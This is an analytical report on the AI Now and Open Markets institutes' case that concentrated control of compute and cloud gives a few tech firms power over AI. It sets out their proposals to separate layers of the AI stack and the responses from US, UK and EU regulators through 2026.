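# The AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute on concentrated computing power and separating the AI stack

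## Why the two institutes see computing power as the chokepoint

The AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute are advocacy research groups that want governments to reduce the control a few large technology companies have over artificial intelligence. Both trace much of that control to compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, including chips, their software and the data centres that house them. Both propose separation, a rule that would bar one company from owning certain layers of the AI stack together. The stack runs from chip design and manufacture, through the data centres that rent out computing power, to AI models and the applications people use.

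The AI Now Institute is a think tank that studies the social effects of AI and the consolidation of power in the technology industry. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West are its co-executive directors. Myers West was previously an AI adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, and she testified to the US Senate on algorithms and competition in December 2023. She wrote the institute's main report on computing power with Jai Vipra, who was at Cornell University by 2025.

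The Open Markets Institute came to AI through its work on monopoly across the economy. Its founder, Barry Lynn, and Max von Thun lead its work on AI. They write in an American antimonopoly tradition that goes back to the fights over railways and oil trusts in the late nineteenth century. Its followers object to monopoly primarily because it gives private owners power over citizens, and only secondarily because it raises prices, so they look for whatever everyone else has to use and ask who owns it. They usually propose breaking up the owner or requiring it to serve everyone on equal terms.

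The two institutes borrow from each other, so their agreement is closer to one shared argument than to two separate findings. Vipra and Myers West set out AI Now's case on compute in *Computational Power and AI* (September 2023), where they cite an essay by Lynn on the history of equal-access rules and thank von Thun for a point about chip subsidies. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) list both men among the contributors to *Artificial Power*.

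### The layers of the stack

In 2023, the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the photolithography machines that the most advanced chips require. These machines print circuits onto silicon with light. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) used them to make chips designed by other firms. It took roughly 70 to 80 percent of the revenue at the leading edge and was about a year ahead of Samsung and Intel. New entrants faced high costs. Vipra and Myers West put the cost of a chip factory at around $7 billion in 2017 and above $20 billion by 2023. TSMC made the high-end chips of both Nvidia and its rival AMD, so it could also choose whose orders to fill first.

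Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many small calculations at once, were at least a year ahead of the competition in design. Nvidia's software, CUDA, protected that lead. Programmers use CUDA to run general computations on Nvidia's chips, and they had built many tools around it over the years. A developer who bought another company's chips had to do more programming or find people with rarer skills. Vipra and Myers West saw rivals to CUDA closing the gap, including PyTorch, a framework from Meta that runs on many kinds of hardware, but they still expected switching to be at least moderately difficult for AI teams.

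Cloud infrastructure, the layer above the chips, is the computing, storage and networking that customers rent from large data centres. Three hyperscalers, Amazon (AWS), Microsoft (Azure) and Google (Google Cloud), dominated it. Scale matters because only some 325 to 1,400 of the world's 10,000 to 30,000 data centres could host the large clusters of chips on which developers train big models.

The hyperscalers were also integrating vertically, meaning that they were expanding into the layers of the supply chain on either side of their own. Google had gone furthest, designing its own AI chips, called TPUs, which it rented out through its cloud and used to develop its Gemini model. Amazon had its own chips too, and Microsoft planned one. Nvidia responded by giving smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave early access to its best chip, the H100, and investing $100 million in CoreWeave. It also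 leased servers inside Microsoft's, Google's and Oracle's data centres so that it could rent them to AI developers itself. "Monopoly" describes this market only loosely, because it had several very strong firms, each depending on another and trying to end that dependence.

### How scarcity turns into dependence

AI Now starts from the observation that developers improve their models largely by making them bigger. From 2015, the compute that went into large-scale models doubled about every 9.9 months. Vipra and Myers West concluded that anyone who wants to compete in large models has to build one larger than the current best. They do not attribute this to engineering alone, drawing on the computer scientist Sara Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a line of research wins because it suits the available machines. Companies that have already paid for enormous data centres have reason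 to keep the field pursuing scale, because that lets them earn their money back.

The same report contains evidence that weakens this premise. OpenAI estimated in 2020 that training a model from 2012 took 44 times less compute than it had originally, whereas hardware progress at its usual pace would have accounted for a factor of 11. Because the cost of training a given model falls quickly, the need for ever more compute constrains companies at the frontier much more than companies content to follow some way behind. Vipra and Myers West answer that the followers mostly use somebody else's model, usually through a contract with a large cloud company.

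Training frontier AI models was already expensive in 2023. Vipra and Myers West estimated that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had probably cost more than $100 million to train, counting the trial and error before the final run. Even companies with money could not always get enough chips. Microsoft listed the availability of GPUs as a risk to its business and reportedly rationed them among its own teams. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the AI developer Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. A company's total spending is not directly comparable with the cost of training one model, but costs have plainly not eased since GPT-4.

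A start-up cannot pay such bills itself. It takes cloud credits (discounted computing), investment or both from a hyperscaler, sometimes before it has launched a product. Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI, became its exclusive cloud provider and gained the exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. Google paid $300 million for about a tenth of Anthropic, and Amazon then took a minority stake worth up to $4 billion. Google also said that 70 percent of generative AI start-ups used its cloud, a number that Vipra and Myers West advise taking "with a grain of salt". In a remark on the AI Now Institute's website, Myers West said of the position of anyone building AI at scale that "there really isn't a path out of it."

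The deals then strengthen the hyperscaler's position. It gets a large customer, a share of the start-up's future profits and a model to offer its other customers. Amazon sold several such models, including Anthropic's, alongside its own in a marketplace called Bedrock. Vipra and Myers West compare Bedrock to an app store and worry about self-preferencing, where a supplier favours its own products over those of rivals that depend on it. They have some evidence that start-ups shared this worry. Some chose Oracle, a much smaller cloud company, because it did not compete with them.

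The last part of the diagnosis is that concentration in compute pushes AI products to market before they are ready, because cloud companies race to lock customers in early. This is the weakest part of the diagnosis. Vipra and Myers West cite AI Now's own earlier writing for it, and they describe an incentive without tracing any particular premature release to it. A race also needs rivals, which is a little at odds with the complaint that there is too little competition. The two claims are consistent only if customers find it very hard to leave a provider once they have chosen one, in which case companies would compete fiercely for a short time and much less afterwards.

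### Who owns the compute in 2026

The cloud market is much larger than when AI Now wrote, but the same three companies still lead it. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55 percent more than a year before.

| Share of cloud infrastructure market | First quarter 2023 | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
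|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 32% | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 23% | 20% | 19% |
| Google (Google Cloud) | 10% | 13% | 16% |

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have together held a little over three-fifths of the market throughout, with Google gaining share and Amazon losing it. The table's figures add up to a fall from 65 to 61 percent, but that comparison may be unreliable because Synergy Research Group, which compiles the data, changed its treatment of Microsoft during the period, according to a footnote in its *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3*. Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows the combined share rising from 61 percent in late 2023 to 63 percent in late 2025. Among the newcomers, SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI, has 3 percent, and Anthropic and CoreWeave have 2 percent each.

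These figures cover all cloud computing, including much that has nothing to do with AI. The best estimates for AI chips alone come from the research organisation Epoch AI, and they show more concentration. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. (Meta and Oracle are not hyperscalers in the sense used above, and Meta has no cloud business.) Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at about a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPUs. The other four had bought most of their AI compute from Nvidia, so Nvidia has kept its place in the stack as well.

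OpenAI and Anthropic, the leading independent developers, own very little of the hardware they use. This is the strongest recent support for AI Now's argument that developers depend on the companies that own computing power. But renting does not seem to have left OpenAI short of compute compared with Google DeepMind, whose parent company is a hyperscaler and owns the largest stock of chips in the world. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for the end of 2025 equivalent to 1.74 million H100 chips for OpenAI and 1.58 million for Google DeepMind. The margins of error overlap, so Google DeepMind may have had more, but either way OpenAI had a comparable amount. The ownership figures show which companies could use their control of hardware to put pressure on others, but not whether they have done so.

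### One chokepoint or several

Both institutes treat compute as only part of the explanation. Kak and Myers West (2023) set out a broader programme for confronting the power of technology companies in *AI Now 2023 Landscape*, published that April. They attributed that power to three advantages: data, compute and geopolitics. The large platforms hold personal and commercial data that nobody else can get. They also benefit from rivalry between states, because a government that sees its AI companies as assets in a contest with China is reluctant to restrain them. In the September report on compute, Vipra and Myers West call compute "one key dimension", alongside data and skilled labour. They give it the most attention because so few firms control it at so many points.

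The Open Markets Institute's *AI in the Public Interest* (November 2023) starts instead from the monopolies that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and others already had in services such as search and online retail, and expects them to extend to AI. Most of the harms it lists are older than generative AI: the decline of journalism, distorted political debate, surveillance advertising, and the abuse of small businesses. Because regulators have limited resources, Open Markets wants them to deal first with threats to individual liberty and democratic institutions. One of its five proposals treats cloud computing as essential infrastructure, and the others cover discrimination by platforms, access to data, copyright, and mergers and partnerships. Open Markets sees computing power as one of several sources of control for companies that were already too powerful before ChatGPT.

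By 2025 AI Now had moved some way towards that view. Brennan and colleagues still argue that the "bigger-is-better" approach suits the companies that control compute, data and talent, but they say much more about what happens after a customer signs up. A consultancy that already runs on Google's cloud, for instance, will find it easiest to put Google's model into its government contracts. They also treat investment as a source of control, noting that large technology companies supplied two-thirds of all investment in generative AI start-ups in 2023. They see higher stakes, too, presenting AI as a means by which a few rich companies could rewrite social and political life. In comments on AI Now's website, Kak concludes that government policy will not be enough unless people affected by AI organise for themselves.

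Brennan and colleagues called AI an unproven technology "with little market demand". That is hard to reconcile with the cloud market's 55 percent growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026, or with the rapidly growing demand for Anthropic's models that Epoch AI describes. Their claim that cloud companies would profit from the building boom has held up better.

Perhaps the most useful addition in *Artificial Power* is its argument that AI start-ups cannot reach enough users without the big platforms' infrastructure. Brennan and colleagues see a sign of this in OpenAI's offer to buy Chrome, Google's web browser, during the court proceedings over how to remedy Google's illegal monopoly in search. If they are right, a developer with all the chips it wanted would still need another company's browser, phone or office software to reach customers.

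## What each institute would separate, and how

Both institutes want to reduce the power over AI that companies get from owning several layers of the stack by making them sell some of those layers. They also want rules on how the remaining owners treat their customers. At first, AI Now wanted to separate neighbouring layers, such as cloud and models, while Open Markets wanted to take the whole cloud business away from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. By 2025 AI Now was also asking for those three companies to lose their cloud businesses.

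### AI Now's three separations

In June 2023, AI Now asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explore "structural interventions" aimed at the largest cloud companies and their commercial AI models (Vipra and Myers West 2023, *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers*). Three months later, in their report on compute, Vipra and Myers West set out seven antitrust measures, including three separations.

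They would separate cloud provision from chip design, so that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could no longer develop their own AI chips. They want to prevent lock-in. Google's programming framework, TensorFlow, works best on Google's TPUs, which in 2023 developers could rent only from Google. A developer who built around TPUs had in effect chosen Google's software, chips and cloud together, and some AI companies avoided the cloud companies' chips for this reason. But the cloud companies design chips partly to depend less on Nvidia, so a ban would remove some of Nvidia's strongest potential competitors.

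The proposal to separate compute hardware from compute software targets Nvidia, whose CUDA software keeps developers tied to its chips. Vipra and Myers West would either split the two businesses or require some interoperability. The second option is much easier to picture, because Nvidia gives CUDA away and earns its money on chips, so an independent CUDA company would need another source of income.

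An interoperability rule would have to cover speed as well as compatibility. In their comments to the FTC, Vipra and Myers West write that developers could technically replace some proprietary frameworks with open-source ones, but that the replacements would be "impractically slow and unwieldy". OpenAI's Triton, an open-source alternative to CUDA, could in theory run on any hardware but at the time ran only on Nvidia's.

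Separating model development from cloud infrastructure would change the hyperscalers' business most. Google, for instance, would have to give up either Gemini or Google Cloud. The main harm this separation would address is self-preferencing. When chips are scarce, a cloud company has reason to keep them for its own models or for those of companies it has invested in. Vipra and Myers West also expect separation to keep some of the data held by cloud companies from going into their models, and to reduce the competitive pressure to release products early.

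They had a real example of a supplier penalising customers who compete with it, though in search rather than compute. Microsoft licenses Bing's search results to smaller search engines, and in 2023 it introduced high fees for any that developed their own alternative to ChatGPT.

Vipra and Myers West argue that separation would also help with safety. If different companies ran cloud and model development, it would be clear which was responsible for a model's safety and security, its design and its data. Regulators could then tailor documentation and testing requirements to each company's role. This argument applies better to arrangements like the one between Microsoft and OpenAI, whose teams worked together on safety reviews and whose products overlapped, than to Google. Google trains Gemini on its own chips in its own data centres, so it is already clear which company is responsible. Splitting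 Google would add a company to the supply chain, and a law would still have to define each company's duties and to whom it owed them. AI Now proposed such duties in 2025, calling for developers at every stage of the supply chain to document the risks they had dealt with and disclose the ones they could not.

### Equal access, mergers, conduct and marketplaces

The other four measures do not require anyone to sell anything. One is a non-discrimination obligation, also called a common carrier duty, on companies that control key points of the stack. Vipra and Myers West describe it as compatible with separation. It would still be useful after separation, because an independent cloud company would have no models of its own to favour but could still favour its biggest customer.

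Vipra and Myers West also want regulators to intervene early against mergers. Their model is the FTC's challenge to Nvidia's purchase of Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. Nvidia gave up the deal in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it. They credit the FTC with keeping any one company from controlling both GPUs and the designs behind many general-purpose processors. They want the same scrutiny when large technology firms buy AI companies or make deals that work like mergers but aren't called mergers. They suspected that Microsoft had structured its investment in OpenAI to avoid the disclosure that US merger law requires.

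To curb anticompetitive conduct, they want authorities to ban restrictive licences and the default bundling of chips with software. Their FTC comments also suggest that Nvidia may have acted anticompetitively by sending its first H100 chips to companies that did not design chips themselves. Those deliveries helped CoreWeave grow into a competitor to the hyperscalers, so a rule against such deliveries would have protected Amazon, Microsoft and Google, at least in the short run.

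The last measure would apply the antitrust principles for online marketplaces to platforms that sell access to AI models. Vipra and Myers West single out Amazon's Bedrock, which they see as a way for Amazon to use its strength in cloud computing to gain a share of the model market. A fair-treatment rule would stop Amazon from giving its own models better terms or a better position than Anthropic's. If Amazon had to leave model development, it would have no models to favour, so this measure matters most where separation fails.

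### Open Markets and the cloud as a utility

In its November 2023 report, the Open Markets Institute proposed a single separation, calling on governments to take cloud computing out of the ownership and control of the largest platforms and regulate it as a public utility. It has since kept both parts of the proposal, but made it more detailed and, in Europe, somewhat more flexible.

The Open Markets Institute's *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI* (2024), a roadmap published with Mozilla, has the fullest argument for separation. Von Thun and Hanley prefer selling off a business to imposing rules on its behaviour, because somebody has to design and monitor such rules and companies find ways around them. They point to Microsoft, which the European Commission fined €561 million in 2013 for breaking its promise to show Windows users a choice of web browsers. Once a company has sold its cloud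 business, that business no longer gains by favouring the company's AI products, so nobody has to check whether it does.

Von Thun and Hanley give three examples of separations. Large technology companies could have to sell their cloud businesses. Regulators could also separate chips from cloud services, for much the same reason AI Now gives. The third example, separating AI models from operating systems, is not on AI Now's 2023 list. A company that owns both can build its model into every phone or computer that runs its operating system and give it features that rival models cannot use. Mozilla has an interest in this separation because its Firefox browser runs on competitors' operating systems.

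The roadmap also treats the models themselves as infrastructure. Von Thun and Hanley thought that other businesses would probably have to build on a small number of models. If the owner of such a model also sold applications, it could give rival applications worse access or cut them off. That reasoning applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as Google. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on other companies' data centres, but application developers depend on their models, so an obligation to treat customers equally would make sense for both data centres and models.

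In May 2025 Max von Thun and Claire Lavin turned the 2023 proposal into a plan. The Open Markets Institute's *Engineering the Cloud Commons* has three parts:

- A dedicated regulator would supervise the cloud as it might supervise electricity. It would audit providers and run stress tests, require interoperability, and make sure that everyone could buy computing power on fair and equal terms.
- Amazon, Microsoft and Google would sell their cloud businesses, which would become independent companies.
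- Governments would move some of their own spending away from the three companies and invest in a limited amount of public computing power.

Another reason Von Thun and Lavin give for the sale is that a company that owns both a cloud and an operating system can use the operating system to lock customers into its cloud. Separating cloud from AI models would not solve this problem, because Microsoft would still own Windows after selling its models.

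The Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act consultation contribution* (2025), written for the European Commission, explains what equal terms would require. Cloud companies would have to publish their prices, show that these were proportionate to their costs, and offer them to all customers. They could no longer tailor discounts and credits to individual customers. This would remove one of the hyperscalers' main ways of attracting AI start-ups, but many start-ups rely on those credits and would lose a discount.

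The Open Markets Institute's emphasis is different in the United States, where its *Submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025) treats utility regulation partly as a protection for free speech. It cites Amazon's decisions to stop hosting WikiLeaks and, after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, the right-wing social network Parler. A duty to serve everyone would limit a cloud company's power to make such decisions on its own.

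The latest and most cautious proposal, von Thun and Colville's *Taming the Hyperscalers* (February 2026), recommended that Europe work towards splitting the three hyperscalers from their cloud businesses, but accepted functional separation as an alternative to a sale. Under functional separation, each company would keep its cloud but run it at arm's length from the rest of the business. This is a large concession, because the owner would still profit whenever the cloud helped its other products, so a regulator would have to watch for the kind of evasion that von Thun and Hanley gave as their reason for preferring sales. The concession may be realistic, since a European authority would find it much easier to impose rules on how an American company runs its European operations than to break the company up.

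### Where the two now draw the line

In the policy chapter of *Artificial Power* (2025), the AI Now Institute still calls for structural separation, in some ways going further than before. It would bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build applications. It would also keep foundation-model companies out of other AI markets, bar chip designers from investing in AI developers, and make large technology companies sell their cloud businesses.

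| Businesses to keep apart | AI Now, 2023 | AI Now, 2025 | Open Markets, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI models | Yes | Yes | Yes, by selling the cloud |
| Cloud and the parent's other businesses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud and chip design | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Chips and their software | Yes, or interoperability | Not listed | Not listed |
| AI models and operating systems | No | Not listed by name | Yes |
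| Chip design and stakes in AI developers | Merger review only | Yes | Not listed |

In its largest change, AI Now has adopted Open Markets' demand for a sale of the whole cloud business. It has also become much stricter about model companies. Read literally, a ban on taking part in "other markets related to AI" could stop OpenAI from selling anything except access to its models, which might rule out even ChatGPT. AI Now does not say where a model ends and an application begins.

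AI Now also wants fixed rules for companies that are not broken up. Cloud companies would be barred from using what they learn from hosting a customer to build a competing product, and from using another part of their business to punish a customer for competing with them. Foundation-model companies would have to make their models work across clouds. A further proposal would ban hyperscalers from investing in or partnering with competing AI companies. This fills a gap in the 2023 list, which left it unclear whether a minority stake like Amazon's in Anthropic counted as taking part in model development.

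What a company could own after a split would depend on which version a government chose. Under AI Now's 2023 plan, Amazon could keep both its shop and its cloud as long as it stopped making models and chips. If Amazon had to sell only its cloud, it could keep its models and would rent computing power like everyone else. The independent AWS could then start developing its own models, and the conflict of interest would return unless a further rule prevented it, such as AI Now's ban on cloud companies in the model market. Von Thun and Hanley say more generally that structural intervention should prevent companies from recombining what a regulator has split.

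None of these sales would make the cloud market less concentrated. An independent AWS would start with the same market share Amazon has now. The Open Markets Institute tells the European Commission that separation would reduce market concentration and resolve geopolitical concerns, but both claims need more support than it gives. Separation might help smaller cloud companies over time by ending the parent companies' subsidies to their cloud businesses. But separation alone would leave Europe dependent on three American companies that are still subject to American law.

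The proposals leave out much of the practical detail. For example, Vipra and Myers West do not say what should happen to Google's in-house chips, the TPUs, if Google sold its cloud business, and neither do von Thun and Hanley. The TPUs serve both Google's own products and its cloud customers. If they were sold with the cloud business, Google would have to rent back the machines it uses to train Gemini. If Google kept them, the new cloud company would lose much of what makes it useful to AI developers. The chip design team could also become a third company, which is closest to what separating chips from cloud seems to require. Open Markets told the European Commission that the companies should sell "the bulk of their cloud operations", but did not define the part they could keep.

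### Who would order a split

Vipra and Myers West addressed their first proposal to the FTC, but their report on compute names no authority that would order or supervise a separation. In 2025 the AI Now Institute acknowledged that many of its measures might need new laws and suggested testing them in American states. It also encouraged workers, customers and competitors to bring their own antitrust suits.

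Open Markets is more specific. In the United States, it wants the FTC and the Department of Justice to seek divestiture once they have established monopolistic behaviour. For Europe, von Thun and Colville want a central EU body to oversee the dominant cloud companies, and stronger use of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on very large platforms.

The antitrust route fits badly with the institute's wish to act before harm occurs, because an authority must first prove that a company broke the law. Von Thun and Hanley acknowledge that this takes a long time. The European Commission's case over Google's shopping service ran from 2010 to 2017, and the appeals lasted until September 2024. EU law also allows the Commission to order a structural remedy only if no equally effective rule on behaviour exists, or if such a rule would burden the company more. Legislation could require separation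 without proof of an abuse, but a legislature would have to pass it.

### Railways, telephones and electricity

Both institutes cite *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) by Lina Khan, a legal scholar who later chaired the FTC. The article reviews earlier American rules that kept the owners of important networks out of neighbouring businesses, in industries including railways, banking, television and telecommunications. Khan identifies several purposes behind these rules, including removing conflicts of interest and stopping companies from using protected profits to enter new markets. Open Markets makes the argument about profits in relation to the cloud, saying that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could absorb early losses there because they had other profitable businesses.

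The railway case most closely resembles AI Now's proposal on models. Some American railways owned coal mines and competed with the independent mines whose coal they carried. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves. A cloud company that trains its own models while renting chips to rival developers is in a similar position to the railways that owned mines.

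Telecommunications offers precedents for both kinds of separation. In the 1970s American regulators let large telephone companies sell data processing only through a separate subsidiary, a form of functional separation. The closest precedent for a sale of the cloud business is from 1984, when AT&T gave up its local telephone networks under a settlement with the government. The networks became independent companies, and AT&T kept its long-distance business, whose competitors needed those networks to reach their customers.

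Open Markets relies most on the comparison with electricity. "Europe wouldn't outsource its power grid to three foreign corporations," von Thun says in the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*. In *Cloud computing is too important to be left to the Big Three*, published in the Financial Times, von Thun compares the cloud to a public utility because people depend on it to pay taxes, check in for flights and see medical results. The comparison supports supervision for safety and reliability better than it supports a break-up. A household has one grid connection and a coal mine often had one railway, but a cloud customer can choose among three large companies and several smaller ones. The case for treating the cloud the same way therefore depends on how hard it is to switch.

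### Public computing power

Governments could also build or buy computing power. AI Now was sceptical of the main American attempt, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which was meant to give researchers shared access to computing power and data. Its planners wanted at least 18 providers so that no single company could capture the programme. Vipra and Myers West replied that chips were so scarce that the government would probably still have to contract with one of the large cloud companies. The bill before Congress in 2023 also did not require the system to work across several clouds. On this view, public money meant to widen access could end up going to the large cloud companies.

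The Open Markets Institute is more supportive of public computing power. Its 2025 submission to the US government named NAIRR and the Department of Energy's supercomputers as ways to build public capacity, and suggested networks of smaller facilities. The institute wants public computing power to hold sensitive government data and serve researchers, non-profits and start-ups that the market serves badly, but does not want the state to replace private cloud companies. In Europe, it warns that nobody knows how much capacity the continent already has, and says cloud companies should have to report theirs before governments pay for more.

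The two positions are closer than they look, because Open Markets also opposes public spending that guarantees business for the hyperscalers. The institutes differ more over construction. In 2025 the AI Now Institute called for governments to stop or slow new data centres until they had rules to protect the environment, local communities and electricity customers. A general pause would make existing data centres more valuable, including the many owned by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would also delay the public facilities that Open Markets wants, unless governments exempted them.

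## What governments took up

Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have accepted much of the two institutes' diagnosis and some of the conduct rules they proposed. None has made a hyperscaler sell its cloud business or give up its AI models. The US Department of Justice came closest when it requested that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, but it withdrew the request after less than four months.

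| Official step | Diagnosis | Rules of conduct | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission staff report, January 2025 | Largely shared | None | None |
| US Department of Justice, Google search case, 2024–25 | Shared in part | Notice of new AI investments | Sale of AI stakes, later withdrawn |
| Warren–Schmitt bill, December 2024 | Shared for defence | For defence contracts only | None |
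| UK Competition and Markets Authority, July 2025 | Shared for cloud | Left to a later investigation | None |
| European Commission, June 2026 | Largely shared, for two companies | Would follow designation | Possible only after repeated breaches |

### The Federal Trade Commission under Lina Khan

In March 2023 the FTC asked the public how the cloud industry worked, including how easily customers could switch providers and how far AI products depended on the cloud. AI Now submitted comments that June, one of about a hundred replies. When FTC staff summarised the replies in November, the main complaints were about software licences, charges for moving data out of a cloud, and contracts that required customers to spend a minimum amount. These problems affect every cloud customer, whether or not it develops AI.

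FTC staff took up the AI argument more directly in a blog post at the end of June 2023. They warned that companies selling both computing power and generative AI could favour themselves and their partners over new entrants. AI Now made almost the same argument against self-preferencing, but it submitted its comments only that month, so the similarity is weak evidence that the comments influenced FTC staff.

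The personal ties are easier to document. Khan, who chaired the FTC from June 2021 to January 2025, had worked for Barry Lynn and been legal director of Open Markets. In 2021 she brought in Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, as advisers on AI. Kak and Myers West then returned to AI Now to lead it. On 15 November 2023 Alvaro Bedoya, an FTC commissioner, gave the keynote at an event the two institutes co-hosted.

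So both institutes could get FTC officials to listen to them. It is harder to judge how much they influenced what the agency did, because Khan was already writing about separation before either institute published its proposals on compute. She drew on the same antimonopoly tradition as they did, and might well have looked into the cloud companies without their prompting.

The FTC's most substantial work on the subject was a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2024 the agency ordered all five companies to hand over information, which gave its staff access to contract terms that AI Now could only infer from press reports. The staff published their report in January 2025, three days before Khan's chairmanship ended.

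It supports AI Now's account of how the deals work. The cloud companies had received equity or a share of revenue, and some rights to be consulted, to exercise control or to exclude competitors. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. Staff saw three risks to competition. Other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, the partners might find it harder to change clouds, and the cloud companies might learn technical and commercial secrets that others couldn't see.

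Staff described how the partnerships could affect competition but did not recommend a remedy or conclude that any company had broken the law. The two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, still dissented from part of the report. Ferguson became chair a few days later.

### Washington after Khan

The new administration closed off some of the institutes' routes into government. President Trump dismissed Bedoya in March 2025, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published that July, called for a review of FTC investigations begun under the previous administration to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. But the FTC had opened a broad antitrust investigation into Microsoft's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses in late 2024, and according to press reports it continued that work under Ferguson.

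After winning its search case against Google, the Department of Justice proposed in November 2024 that Google sell Chrome and its holdings in AI companies that might compete with search, including its stake in Anthropic. Selling the AI holdings would have achieved part of the investment ban that AI Now proposed in 2025.

Anthropic opposed a forced sale of Google's stake in the company, arguing that it would lower Anthropic's value and hurt competition. In March 2025 the Justice Department dropped the demand, saying a forced sale might have unintended consequences, and instead proposed requiring Google to give notice of future AI investments. In September, Judge Amit Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. The episode is awkward for supporters of separation because Anthropic opposed a sale that would have freed it from a powerful investor. But Anthropic needed Google's money, and a company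 in that position would be expected to object.

The bill in Congress closest to the institutes' concerns covers only Defense Department purchases. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, introduced the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act in December 2024. It would require the department to hold a competition when it buys cloud services or AI models, and to favour arrangements that let it use several clouds at once. The government would keep control of its data, and suppliers could not use it to train commercial models without permission.

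The bill resembles the part of Open Markets' plan that uses public spending to weaken the three hyperscalers, and it does not require any company to sell anything. It has a political advantage over a break-up because a senator who distrusts regulation can still object to the armed forces depending on one supplier. But a start-up renting chips from Amazon would gain nothing from the bill unless it also sold to the Pentagon.

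### The United Kingdom's finding without a remedy

British regulators reached a similar view of the cloud, in work that began before either institute published its proposals. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened a study of the cloud market in October 2022. A year later it reported that Amazon and Microsoft together had 70 to 80 percent of the British market for cloud infrastructure, and referred the matter to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which has stronger powers.

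The CMA's inquiry group published its final decision on 31 July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of customer spending on cloud services, with Google far behind. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed provider in a year, which the group blamed on technical differences between clouds and charges for moving data out. These findings are the best official evidence for the institutes' claim that customers are locked in, although most of those customers were businesses that did not develop AI.

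Many businesses want to run Microsoft programs, such as Windows Server, on Amazon's or Google's cloud. The group also concluded that Microsoft's licensing terms for these programs made those clouds less able to compete. Open Markets makes the same complaint when it argues that a company should not own both a cloud and an operating system. The remedy would help Amazon and Google, two of the companies that Open Markets wants to break up.

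A British market investigation can end in a forced sale, as it did in 2009, when the CMA's predecessor made the airport company BAA sell Gatwick and Stansted. The group investigating the cloud market did not order a sale. It recommended that the CMA give priority, early in 2026, to investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status". Under a 2024 law, the CMA can write rules for individual companies with that status. Those powers could in principle extend to separation, but the CMA would first have to investigate and designate the company, and then justify the remedy.

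The CMA examined the same three partnerships as the FTC and concluded that none qualified for a full review under existing merger law. It accepted that Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not find that this had grown into control. These decisions give some support to AI Now's complaint that such investments escape merger law, and to its view that authorities would need new legislation.

### Europe's two gatekeepers

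The European Union has gone furthest. Under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), it can place special duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The European Commission opened three inquiries on 18 November 2025, according to its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025). It opened two to determine whether Amazon and Microsoft should be gatekeepers for AWS and Azure, and the third to assess whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing.

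On 25 June 2026 the Commission told both companies that its preliminary answer to the first question was yes. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives the reasons. AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU, and their capacity and investment seem to have grown well beyond their competitors'. Customers face high costs if they leave. The two companies' AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and both appear to keep much of the new demand for AI inside their own ecosystems.

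The last of these reasons is closest to AI Now's diagnosis, because the Commission also treats AI as strengthening an existing position in cloud computing.

#### The argument over "gateway"

Neither service meets the DMA's numerical tests, which require at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The law lets the Commission designate a company anyway if it has a significant impact on the EU market, holds an entrenched position and runs an important gateway through which businesses reach end users. The Commission takes Amazon and Microsoft's existing gatekeeper status for other services as evidence of their impact, and their long lead in the market as evidence that their position is entrenched.

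The gateway condition is harder for cloud services to satisfy. An online marketplace connects sellers with shoppers, but a bank that rents servers from AWS reaches its customers through its own website or app, and Amazon does not choose which bank they see. One can therefore argue that a cloud is an input to a business, like electricity or office space, rather than the kind of intermediary the DMA regulates.

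The DMA lists cloud computing among the services it covers, so its drafters must have thought that a cloud could sometimes be a gateway. Hardly any cloud infrastructure could qualify if a gateway had to introduce buyers to sellers. The bank's customers also cannot reach it when its cloud fails. But listing cloud computing does not prove that these two clouds meet the condition, and a court could require more than size and high switching costs. The comparison with electricity supports Open Markets' case for regulating the cloud as a utility, but it also makes the cloud look less like a gateway.

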